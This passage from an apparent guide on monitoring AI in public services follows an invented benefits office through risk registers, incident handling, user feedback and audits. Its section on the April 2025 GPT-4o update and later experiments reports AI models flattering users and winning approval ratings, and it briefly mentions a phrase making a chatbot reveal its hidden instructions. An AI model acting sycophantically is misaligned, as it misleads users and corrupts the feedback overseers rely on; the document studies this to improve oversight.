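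When an alarm sounds, a second caseworker should first regrade some of the answers to check whether the grading has changed rather than the chatbot. The office can then check the answers to the fixed questions for signs of an unannounced update and compare the error rate within each topic. If the overall rate has risen only because people ask more about income, the rates within topics will be the same as before. In the meantime, a named manager needs the authority to send the affected questions to staff. If only a committee that meets monthly can do this, detecting the problem two weeks sooner won't help applicants much.

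### How often to check

Workshop participants also asked whether the calendar or particular events should determine how often an organisation checks its AI. A medical pilot in Utah uses both. In October 2026 Nolla Health began letting an AI issue adults' first prescriptions for topical acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. Human review loosens in three stages, according to the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

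1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. According to the company, moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

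These conditions are sensible, but the number of patients limits what they can show. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A treatment that seriously harmed 1 patient in 500 would have a 37% chance of harming none of the first 500. That chance of missing the harm is probably acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for a drug that can cause cardiac arrest.

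Agreement with physicians is also a proxy for correct treatment. Having two physicians judge each case independently shows how often they agree with each other. If they agree only 90% of the time, the 95% target should be reconsidered. Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, so the AI would meet the target by maintaining that performance, without improving.

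The third stage would be slow to reveal an uncommon mistake that causes no obvious side effect. Suppose the AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and chooses the wrong cream for 1% of patients. A 10% sample contains 30 prescriptions and has only a 26% chance of including even one mistake. After three months, the chance is about 60%.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has longer review stages. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months the AI generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since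 started an independent review.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, also makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring during the 12-month pilot and stops it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Nolla may share data with state-vetted auditors if it removes patients' identities first.

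The benefits office could relax its checks after a set number of good results as well, instead of on a set date. It would also need a rule for tightening them again. If the supplier replaces the chatbot's model, the 4,000 answers that caseworkers audited will have come from a different system, so the office should go back to checking every answer on risky topics until it has results for the new one.

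### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, which it calls post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems so that they can quickly spot any need for corrective or preventive action, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* sets out. They must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents.

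The 2024 text of the EU AI Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to publish guidance on the plan instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including benefits tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI embedded in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish their work. Providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply.

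It is less clear whether the delay formally covers monitoring. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as applying to most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, but the monitoring duty is in Article 72, part of Chapter IX. The monitoring plan is part of the documentation that Chapter III requires, so in practice the monitoring duty will probably start at the same time as the Chapter III obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline also has a separate entry for systems intended for public authorities, so a benefits office in Lyon should check which date applies to a tool it already uses.

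The duty falls on the provider, which would usually be the office's supplier. But the supplier can't see which flags caseworkers overturned or which applicants later won an appeal. The contract should therefore state which of these records the office will share, how soon, and how applicants' privacy will be protected. The office should also keep its own charts, because the supplier might average its results over fifty cities and miss a fault that affects only one.

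## Risk registers and incident reports

By this stage the benefits office has dozens of results from audits, attack tests, trials and control charts. A manager with two spare caseworkers can't tell from them which problem to work on first. A risk register collects the results in a maintained list of risks, with a measure, threshold, owner and status for each.

### One row of the register

Suppose caseworkers have audited the chatbot for ten weeks. Staff still answer the questions about income, so applicants see only the chatbot's answers on other topics. The row for misstated rules might look like this (every entry is invented):

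| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot misstates a benefit rule, and an applicant who relies on the answer loses money or a right |
| Who is harmed | Applicants, above all those with no savings and nobody else to ask |
| Measure | Share of answers shown to applicants that misstate the rules, from the weekly random audit |
| Latest value | 1.8% (58 of 3,200 answers), 95% interval 1.4% to 2.3% |
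| Threshold | 2% |
| Action | Above the threshold, staff take over the topics with the most misstatements |
| Owner | Head of enquiries, who can close a topic without asking a committee |
| Status | Income questions closed to the chatbot, other topics open |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or at once if the supplier changes the model |

The estimate is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it, so the office needs a rule for such cases in advance. Closing a topic only when the whole interval is above 2% could leave a bad chatbot running for months, while closing it unless the whole interval is below 2% would shut down almost any topic with a small sample. A reasonable compromise is to close a topic when the estimate rises above 2% and reopen it only when the upper end of the interval is below 2%. A topic with an error rate of 1% would then need about 380 audited answers to reopen.

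The city will have similar lists for its payroll software and its network. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends feeding technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole organisation, so that senior managers see these risks beside all the others. This summary can leave out important detail. If the city's profile shows only an amber light for the chatbot, councillors can't tell whether the rating is based on 3,200 audited answers or somebody's guess. The profile should also include the measured value and its interval.

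### Why multiplying grades misleads

To rank risks, many organisations grade likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The office might use these grades:

| Grade | Times a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 | Under £10 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | £10 to £99 |
| 3 | 10 to 99 | £100 to £999 |
| 4 | 100 to 999 | £1,000 to £9,999 |
| 5 | 1,000 or more | £10,000 or more |

Suppose the chatbot sends 12 people a year to the wrong form, which costs each of them £150. That is grade 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, a score of 9. It also wrongly tells 8 people a year that they are too late to appeal, which costs each of them £9,000. That is grade 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, a score of 8. The office would deal with the form error first, although it costs applicants £1,800 a year and the appeal error costs them £72,000.

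Part of the problem is that grades are ranks, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. Each grade in this table is about ten times the one below, so adding the grades would come closer to multiplying the real quantities. But adding gives 6 for both risks and still hides a fortyfold difference between them, because a loss of £1,000 gets the same grade as a loss of £9,000. Louis Anthony Cox analysed these problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and showed that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they often are, a matrix can rank risks worse than a random draw would.

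The office can avoid this by estimating the number of events and the loss from each in ordinary units, with ranges. If 5 to 25 people a year get the wrong form and lose £50 to £200 each, the annual cost is £250 to £5,000. If 3 to 20 people a year miss an appeal and lose £2,000 to £15,000 each, the annual cost is £6,000 to £300,000. These ranges are rough, but they don't overlap, so missed appeals are the larger risk. When ranges do overlap, the office can collect more data or accept that it doesn't know which risk is larger.

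Money is a poor unit for the most serious harms, so these have separate limits, as in the safety tests. Grades are still useful in a first meeting, when nobody has any numbers and the staff only need to decide which risks to examine, but doing arithmetic with them gives misleading results.

### How US bank examiners sort AI uses

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for the bank supervisor's examiners to assess how banks use AI. It includes an illustrative method for assigning risk tiers, in which the OCC suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, the agency given to the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

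Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists more detailed factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do and how it depends on other systems. A bank may assess each use before release and again after any material change.

By these criteria, the office's flagging tool would become riskier if managers let it suspend payments on its own, even if nobody changed its code. A system shouldn't get a lower tier because of a human check until someone has measured how many mistakes the check catches. In the earlier example, caseworkers corrected only 60% of the tool's wrong flags.

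Riskier uses may call for stronger controls. Under the framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. A bank may match its metrics and thresholds to the system's consequences, autonomy and rate of change. It may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For more consequential or autonomous uses, it may also rehearse detecting a failure, suspending the system and working without it.

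Morrison Foerster points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. A bank therefore can't breach it, but one that knows what its examiner is likely to ask will probably prepare an answer anyway.

The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. A bank's equivalent of the flagging tool would be a conventional predictive model, which falls under guidance that the OCC (2026) issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should validate a model in proportion to its complexity and importance, generally before first use. They may make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add compensating controls. Models from outside suppliers also need validation and continuing monitoring. American Banker's *State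 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators have produced their own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations.

### Risks that have no metric yet

Some of the office's worst risks have no number to put in the register, such as the claims lost when eligible people read a wrong answer and never apply. Leaving this risk out would make it look like zero, so the office can enter "not measured" as the latest value and fill in the rest of the row.

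Leading signs are events that tend to come before a harm or accompany it. The office could track the share of conversations about eligibility that aren't followed by a claim within 30 days. A rise from 20% to 30% would be a reason to read some of those conversations, but it wouldn't prove harm, since the chatbot may have correctly told more people that they don't qualify.

Expert judgement can supply a rough figure if the office collects it carefully. Suppose four caseworkers and a welfare adviser independently estimate how many eligible people a month give up because of a wrong answer. They say 5, 8, 10, 15 and 60. The adviser chose 60 because she meets people the caseworkers never see, who have stopped dealing with the office. After reading one another's reasons, they estimate again in private and say 10, 12, 20, 25 and 50. The register should record the median of 20, the range of 10 to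 50 and the adviser's reason, because she may be the only one with relevant evidence.

The office can check these guesses against the audit. The chatbot shows applicants about 8,000 answers a month, of which about 145 misstate a rule, so it probably doesn't deter many more than 145 people a month. The office can also test the experts with questions it already knows the answers to. If an expert gives ten ranges that she is 90% sure of and only five contain the right answer, her ranges are too narrow. An expert whose ranges were as reliable as claimed would do that badly less than once in 500 such tests.

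To find flaws that nobody on its staff has imagined, the office could run a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for each new flaw they demonstrate. The programme could use a test copy of the chatbot filled with invented applicants, so that nobody has to break into a real applicant's file to earn the money. The number of reports doesn't measure risk, because doubling the reward might double the reports without any change to the chatbot.

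Finally, the row should include a date for trying again, because without one a temporary guess tends to become the official figure. NIST recommends developing new metrics when existing ones don't help with repairs and upgrades. If the office plans a household survey in June, the row should list the survey, its question about abandoned claims and the person who will replace the experts' 20 with the result.

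### From an incident to a new test

Suppose an applicant tells a caseworker on 3 March that the chatbot said she had 14 days to appeal, when the rules allow a month. She has missed the false deadline and thought she had lost her chance.

One report rarely shows the full extent of a fault, so the office searches its logs. It finds the same answer in six conversations, the earliest on 9 February. The weekly audit covers about one answer in six, so it had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all six. The auditors did nothing wrong, but the audit can easily miss a fault that affects few people.

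The office then grades the incident by the harm it did and the harm it could have done. Two of the six people have missed the real deadline as well, and each could lose thousands of pounds, but the other four still have time. A grade based only on losses so far would give the incident low priority while a phone call could still prevent further losses.

The supplier updated the model on 9 February, and the rulebook that the chatbot consults still contains an outdated page. Blaming the error on "hallucination" would not show what to repair, so the office asks the old and new versions of the model the same question, with and without the page. Only the new version with the outdated page gets the deadline wrong, so restoring the old version or deleting the page would stop the error. The office can delete the page the same afternoon.

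That repairs the chatbot but doesn't help the six people, so staff phone all of them and accept late appeals from the two who missed the deadline. The incident record should stay open until this is done. If the team closes it when the software works again, its repair times will look good even though two applicants still don't have their money.

The office should also add a question about appeals, in several wordings, to its weekly set, along with questions about other deadlines on old pages. It should run the new questions on the faulty combination first. If that combination answers them correctly, they wouldn't have caught the fault. The office should leave the new questions out of the misstatement rate, as it does the caseworkers' questions about rare situations.

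NIST suggests reporting the time to respond and the time to repair. Here the fault went unnoticed for 22 days and was repaired less than a day after it was found. Faster repair would have made almost no difference, so the office should focus on detection.

### What incident databases can count

Incidents elsewhere can also suggest tests. Three public collections differ in where their cases come from and what they include:

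| Collection | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit public reports, mostly news stories, and editors group them into incidents | Alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software searches and classifies news from around the world | Incidents that led to harm and, separately, hazards that plausibly could |
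| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model classifies cases from the AI Incident Database | The database's cases, sorted by type of risk, cause and severity of harm |

Human editors can notice that two articles describe one event, but they cover fewer events than software that scans the news continuously. The MIT tracker makes it easier to find, for example, all the cases involving privacy. It can't independently confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database, because both contain the same cases.

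None of the three can show how often AI systems cause harm. The number of incidents in the press is roughly:

press count = uses × harms per use × share of harms the press reports

Suppose people use AI three times as much as last year, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harms. The number of reported incidents would triple even though the systems had become safer. The number could also fall while the systems became more dangerous, if editors lost interest in the subject. A delayed rent payment is unlikely to make the news, so the office's 900 wrong flags a month might never add a case to any of the collections.

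The databases are more useful as lists of things that can go wrong than as measures of likelihood, because a problem with fifty times as many reports isn't necessarily fifty times as likely. One confirmed case of a chatbot inventing a rule is enough reason for the office to test for it.

### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often has nowhere obvious to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes adopting a practice from software security, where researchers tell the maker about a weakness and agree when to publish it. The paper calls for standard reports, and for developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaws and legally protect researchers who act in good faith. It also calls for shared channels to pass reports to everyone affected, because the same flaw may appear in several companies' models.

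*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared 12 reporting systems and found little consistency. Only three let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. To identify the model, most forms record only its name. Developers also need the version and how the person accessed it, since the same model may run on a website and inside other companies' products. The paper found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors.

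One free tool for reporting AI flaws, developed after consultations with 49 experts, has six required fields. The person reporting first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the tool directs them to the proper authorities instead of taking a report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For all other flaws, it produces one machine-readable report that the person can download or send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

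Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to the tool, which is progress on the shared channels, but a reporting form can't give researchers legal protection or make a company repair flaws. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers, but they leave it to future work to test whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Their tool stores no reports itself, but each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

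A city office would use such a tool mainly to report problems in a model it buys. For example, a certain phrase might make the office's chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. If the office reported this only to its supplier, the company that made the underlying model might never find out.

### Reporting duties in law

Reporting a flaw is usually voluntary, but some laws require companies to report serious incidents:

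| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it, 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
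| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

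The American laws cover a few large companies and extreme events. Neither would require a city office in California or New York to report a chatbot that misstated an appeal deadline, or a flagging tool that delayed 900 payments.

The European duty covers more ordinary systems, including benefits tools, and will probably matter in practice from December 2027. If an office in Lyon found that its flagging tool had unlawfully discriminated against applicants, the supplier might have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. The office would have to tell the supplier immediately, so the contract should name someone to receive these messages. A chatbot that only explains the rules may not count as high-risk, even though a wrong answer can harm an applicant as much as a wrong flag.

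Short reporting deadlines also protect people less than they seem to, because the main time limits under the European and Californian rules start when a company learns of an incident, not when the harm begins. In the invented case of the appeal deadline, the chatbot gave wrong advice for 22 days before any such limit would have started.

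## Feedback from users

Users find faults that no tester thought of, but most never report them, and those who do aren't typical of the rest. One benefits office learned that its AI system had given a false appeal deadline because an applicant mentioned it to a caseworker. Five other people had read the same answer and told nobody.

### What each channel can show

| Channel | What it can show | What it can't show |
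|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | A sudden change in how people react, often within hours | Why they reacted, or whether the answer was right |
| Free-text reports | A particular fault, including one nobody had tested for | How common the fault is |
| Surveys | How many people give each answer to the same question | Anything people didn't notice or misjudged, and the views of those who don't reply |
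| Interviews | How someone understood an answer and what she did next | How many others did the same |
| Signs gathered without asking, such as rephrased questions or abandoned tasks | Trouble among people who would never fill in a form | Whether someone left because she was satisfied or because she gave up |

Feedback inferred from users' behavior is easy to overinterpret. If a benefits office phoned 100 people who had asked about a benefit but not claimed it online, it might find that 60 had correctly learned that they didn't qualify, 25 had claimed by phone and only 15 had given up. The worst mistakes may leave no sign, because someone given a clear but false deadline has no reason to ask again.

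Survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had improved their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap, because people with AI take on less important tasks that they can now do quickly. The office would have a similar problem if it wanted to know whether applicants had claimed the right benefit but asked them whether the chatbot was fast.

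### Who leaves a rating

Suppose 10% of 10,000 chats are bad, meaning the person leaves without a correct and usable answer. People rate 6% of the bad chats and 2% of the good ones. If they always judge correctly, they give 60 negative ratings and 180 positive ones, so 25% of ratings are negative, although only 10% of chats were bad.

The supplier then adds a rating button that appears when somebody thanks the chatbot, and this doubles the number of ratings for good chats. There are now 60 negative ratings and 360 positive ones, so the negative share falls from 25% to 14% although the chatbot has not improved. The button could also hide a decline. If bad chats had risen from 10% to 18% of all chats at the same time, the negative share would have stayed at about 25%.

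The ratio of negative to positive ratings is the product of two others:

negative / positive = (bad chats / good chats) × (share of bad chats rated / share of good chats rated)

This fell from 1/3 (1/9 × 3) before the change to 1/6 (1/9 × 1.5) afterwards. Only the first factor, 1/9, measures how well the chatbot works.

One remedy is to ask a random sample of users for a rating. Suppose the office asks after 1,000 chats, and 50% of people with bad chats reply but only 40% of those with good ones. It gets 50 negative ratings and 360 positive ones, or 12% negative, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. That is still slightly above the true rate of 10%, but much closer to it than 25%.

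Weighting corrects for groups that leave ratings less often than others. If phone users have 60% of the chats but leave only 30% of the ratings, and 30% of their ratings are negative compared with 10% for everyone else, then 16% of all ratings are negative. Weighting each group by its share of chats raises that figure to 22%. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group, so it wouldn't help if dissatisfied phone users were more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones.

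The office can also compare user ratings with the results of its random audit. An audit of 500 chats would include only about 12 that users had rated, so caseworkers should grade the other rated chats as well. They might find that the chatbot misstated a rule in 4 of the 180 chats with positive ratings, which could cost those four users money.

The audit already measures how often the chatbot is wrong, so user ratings add little to that estimate. They are more useful as an early warning, provided the office compares ratings only from periods when the rating button was the same.

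### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. (Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them.)

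OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

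The company's automated tests before release generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Such tests partly use thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

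Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to the company, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives a somewhat different account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B test had preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

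OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

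OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also planned to publish known limitations, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

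Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored after the withdrawal was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

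The benefits office could decide in advance that any two experienced caseworkers can delay an update for a week if its answers seem wrong to them. That would give staff time to design a test to check their vague impression.

### Experiments on flattery

Experiments confirm that people tend to rate flattering answers highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour the model endorsed became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet participants across the experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two experiments they were 13% more inclined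 to use the flattering model again.

These experiments had no neutral model, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without labels, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering model. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to mention objective advice.

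The same researchers ran a three-week experiment that casts doubt on long-term satisfaction as a remedy. Participants who used the flattering model consistently found its conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one did, and felt better understood by it as the weeks passed. The harm appeared only when the researchers asked about satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A company that asked users only about its product, even after several weeks, would have missed this.

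Extra flattery doesn't always raise ratings, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. People rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, but they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version was already very agreeable. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehood over truth.

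A benefits chatbot often has to give people bad news. Suppose 70% of the people who ask whether they qualify for benefits do qualify, and 90% of people approve of a "yes" but only 50% approve of a "no". A chatbot that was always right would get 78% approval. If it wrongly told half of the unqualified people that they qualified, its approval would rise to 84%, but 15% of its answers would be wrong. The office running the chatbot should therefore report ratings separately for people who qualify and people who don't, and never choose between versions on approval alone.

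### When people misjudge their own work

Staff can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

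Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long each task took. But recording how long a task took is easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions, as respondents must in most productivity surveys. The researchers also had screen recordings to check how the developers worked.

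The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer AI. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks a speedup is likely but considers the data unreliable for estimating its size. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most.

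METR's survey of technical workers had similar weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

If caseworkers at the benefits office say that the flagging tool saves them ten minutes a file, the office should check that claim. It could randomly choose which files to show with the tool's output and have the case system record how long each file takes. Caseworkers shouldn't choose which files go into the comparison, because that would repeat the problem in METR's second trial.

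### From a comment to a repair

Suppose an office receives 500 comments about a chatbot in a month. Staff first group the duplicates and keep every sender's details, because 40 copies of the same letter from an advice centre may describe one fault but come from 40 people who have lost money.

Next, staff sort the comments into categories, grade their severity and assign each problem to someone who can fix it:

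| Problem | Senders | Category | Severity | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot said there was no need to report a lodger | 3 | Misstated rule | High, because they may have to repay money | Head of enquiries, the same day |
| The greeting is too cheerful | 80 | Tone | Low | Supplier, for the next update |
| The rent limit is too low | 25 | Complaint about the rule, not the chatbot | Outside the chatbot team's control | Benefits policy team |

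The number of comments about a problem is a poor guide to its severity. If the office ranked problems that way, it would fix the greeting first. Angry wording is also a poor guide, because people who don't yet know how a mistake will affect them may write calmly.

A language model can do the first sort, but the office should set it to mark too many comments as urgent rather than too few. Reading 50 harmless comments might take a caseworker an hour, while overlooking the one about the lodger could leave three people in debt. Staff should also read a random sample of the comments the model marked as minor.

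After the repair, the office adds a question about the fault to its weekly tests, as it did for the appeal deadline. It then tells the people who reported the problem what was wrong, what has changed and whether they need to do anything. People who never get a reply may not report the next fault, and the office could mistake the resulting fall in comments for an improvement. It can't reply to an anonymous thumbs down, so the rating button should let people leave contact details if they want to.

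The usual measure of this process, the average time to close a report, can be misleading because it excludes reports that are still open. If staff close 60 of 100 reports in a median of three days and leave the other 40 open for months, the median is still three days. The office should instead publish the share of all reports that it closed within 30 days, broken down by severity.

### Summarising chats with Clio

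Most chats produce no rating or comment, and having staff read them all would be slow and intrusive. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models without anyone reading individual ones. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of how private information might be extracted from such summaries, describe the main steps:

1. A language model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out personal details.
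2. A second model converts these notes into numbers, which lets software group similar conversations.
3. A third model writes a summary of each group, and Clio drops groups that are too small.
4. A fourth model grades the summaries for privacy, from 1 for those with direct identifiers such as names to 5 for those with only general details.

Clio then arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and narrow down to requests for help with a dark comedy. At the benefits office, a similar tool might show that 3% of chats concern student grants, a subject missing from the test questions. The tool would cover people who never leave ratings, though not those who never use the chatbot. But a summary of what people asked wouldn't show whether the answers were right.

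A higher minimum group size protects privacy but hides detail. The false appeal deadline appeared in six conversations. With a minimum of ten, the tool would have hidden the fault by dropping those conversations or merging them into a larger group about appeals. A minimum of three might have revealed it, but might also have revealed a group of four people asking how to move a claim away from a violent partner. If the summary also named their district, someone who knew one of them might recognise her.

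Clio's safeguards depend largely on language models following instructions, so unlike differential privacy, they don't set a mathematical limit on what can leak. The office could test its own version by adding invented chats that contain a distinctive personal detail and searching the summaries for it. The office could also check how much useful detail the tool loses by adding chats about three made-up faults, with 5 chats about the first, 10 about the second and 20 about the third, and seeing which faults an analyst can still find.

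## Complaints, appeals and consultation of affected people

Applicants can rate the chatbot's answers or report a fault in them, but they never see the flagging tool. The office hears from an applicant the tool wrongly flags only if she learns of her refusal, notices a mistake in it and decides to challenge it.

Many people affected by a wrong decision never complain or appeal. A claimant may not receive the decision letter because it went to an old address. If she does receive it, it may say only that she "does not meet the conditions", so she can't see that the office, for example, counted a former job as a current one. She probably doesn't know that AI flagged her file, so even if she complains, she won't mention the tool. An appeal may also cost her a day's pay, or she may worry that it will lead the office to look for other problems in her claim.

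### Michigan's fraud system

In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud and collected the money. The system followed fixed "logic trees" and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that describes the process in detail.

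When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had committed fraud, although the form did not mention this consequence. In the next notice, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had lied. They then had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the finding only after that deadline had passed.

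Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. By February 2014 it was charging her $32,748, mostly in penalties, and it later took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She says she found out when she tried to claim again in 2017. She accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake, and MiDAS could not distinguish mistakes from deliberate misreporting.

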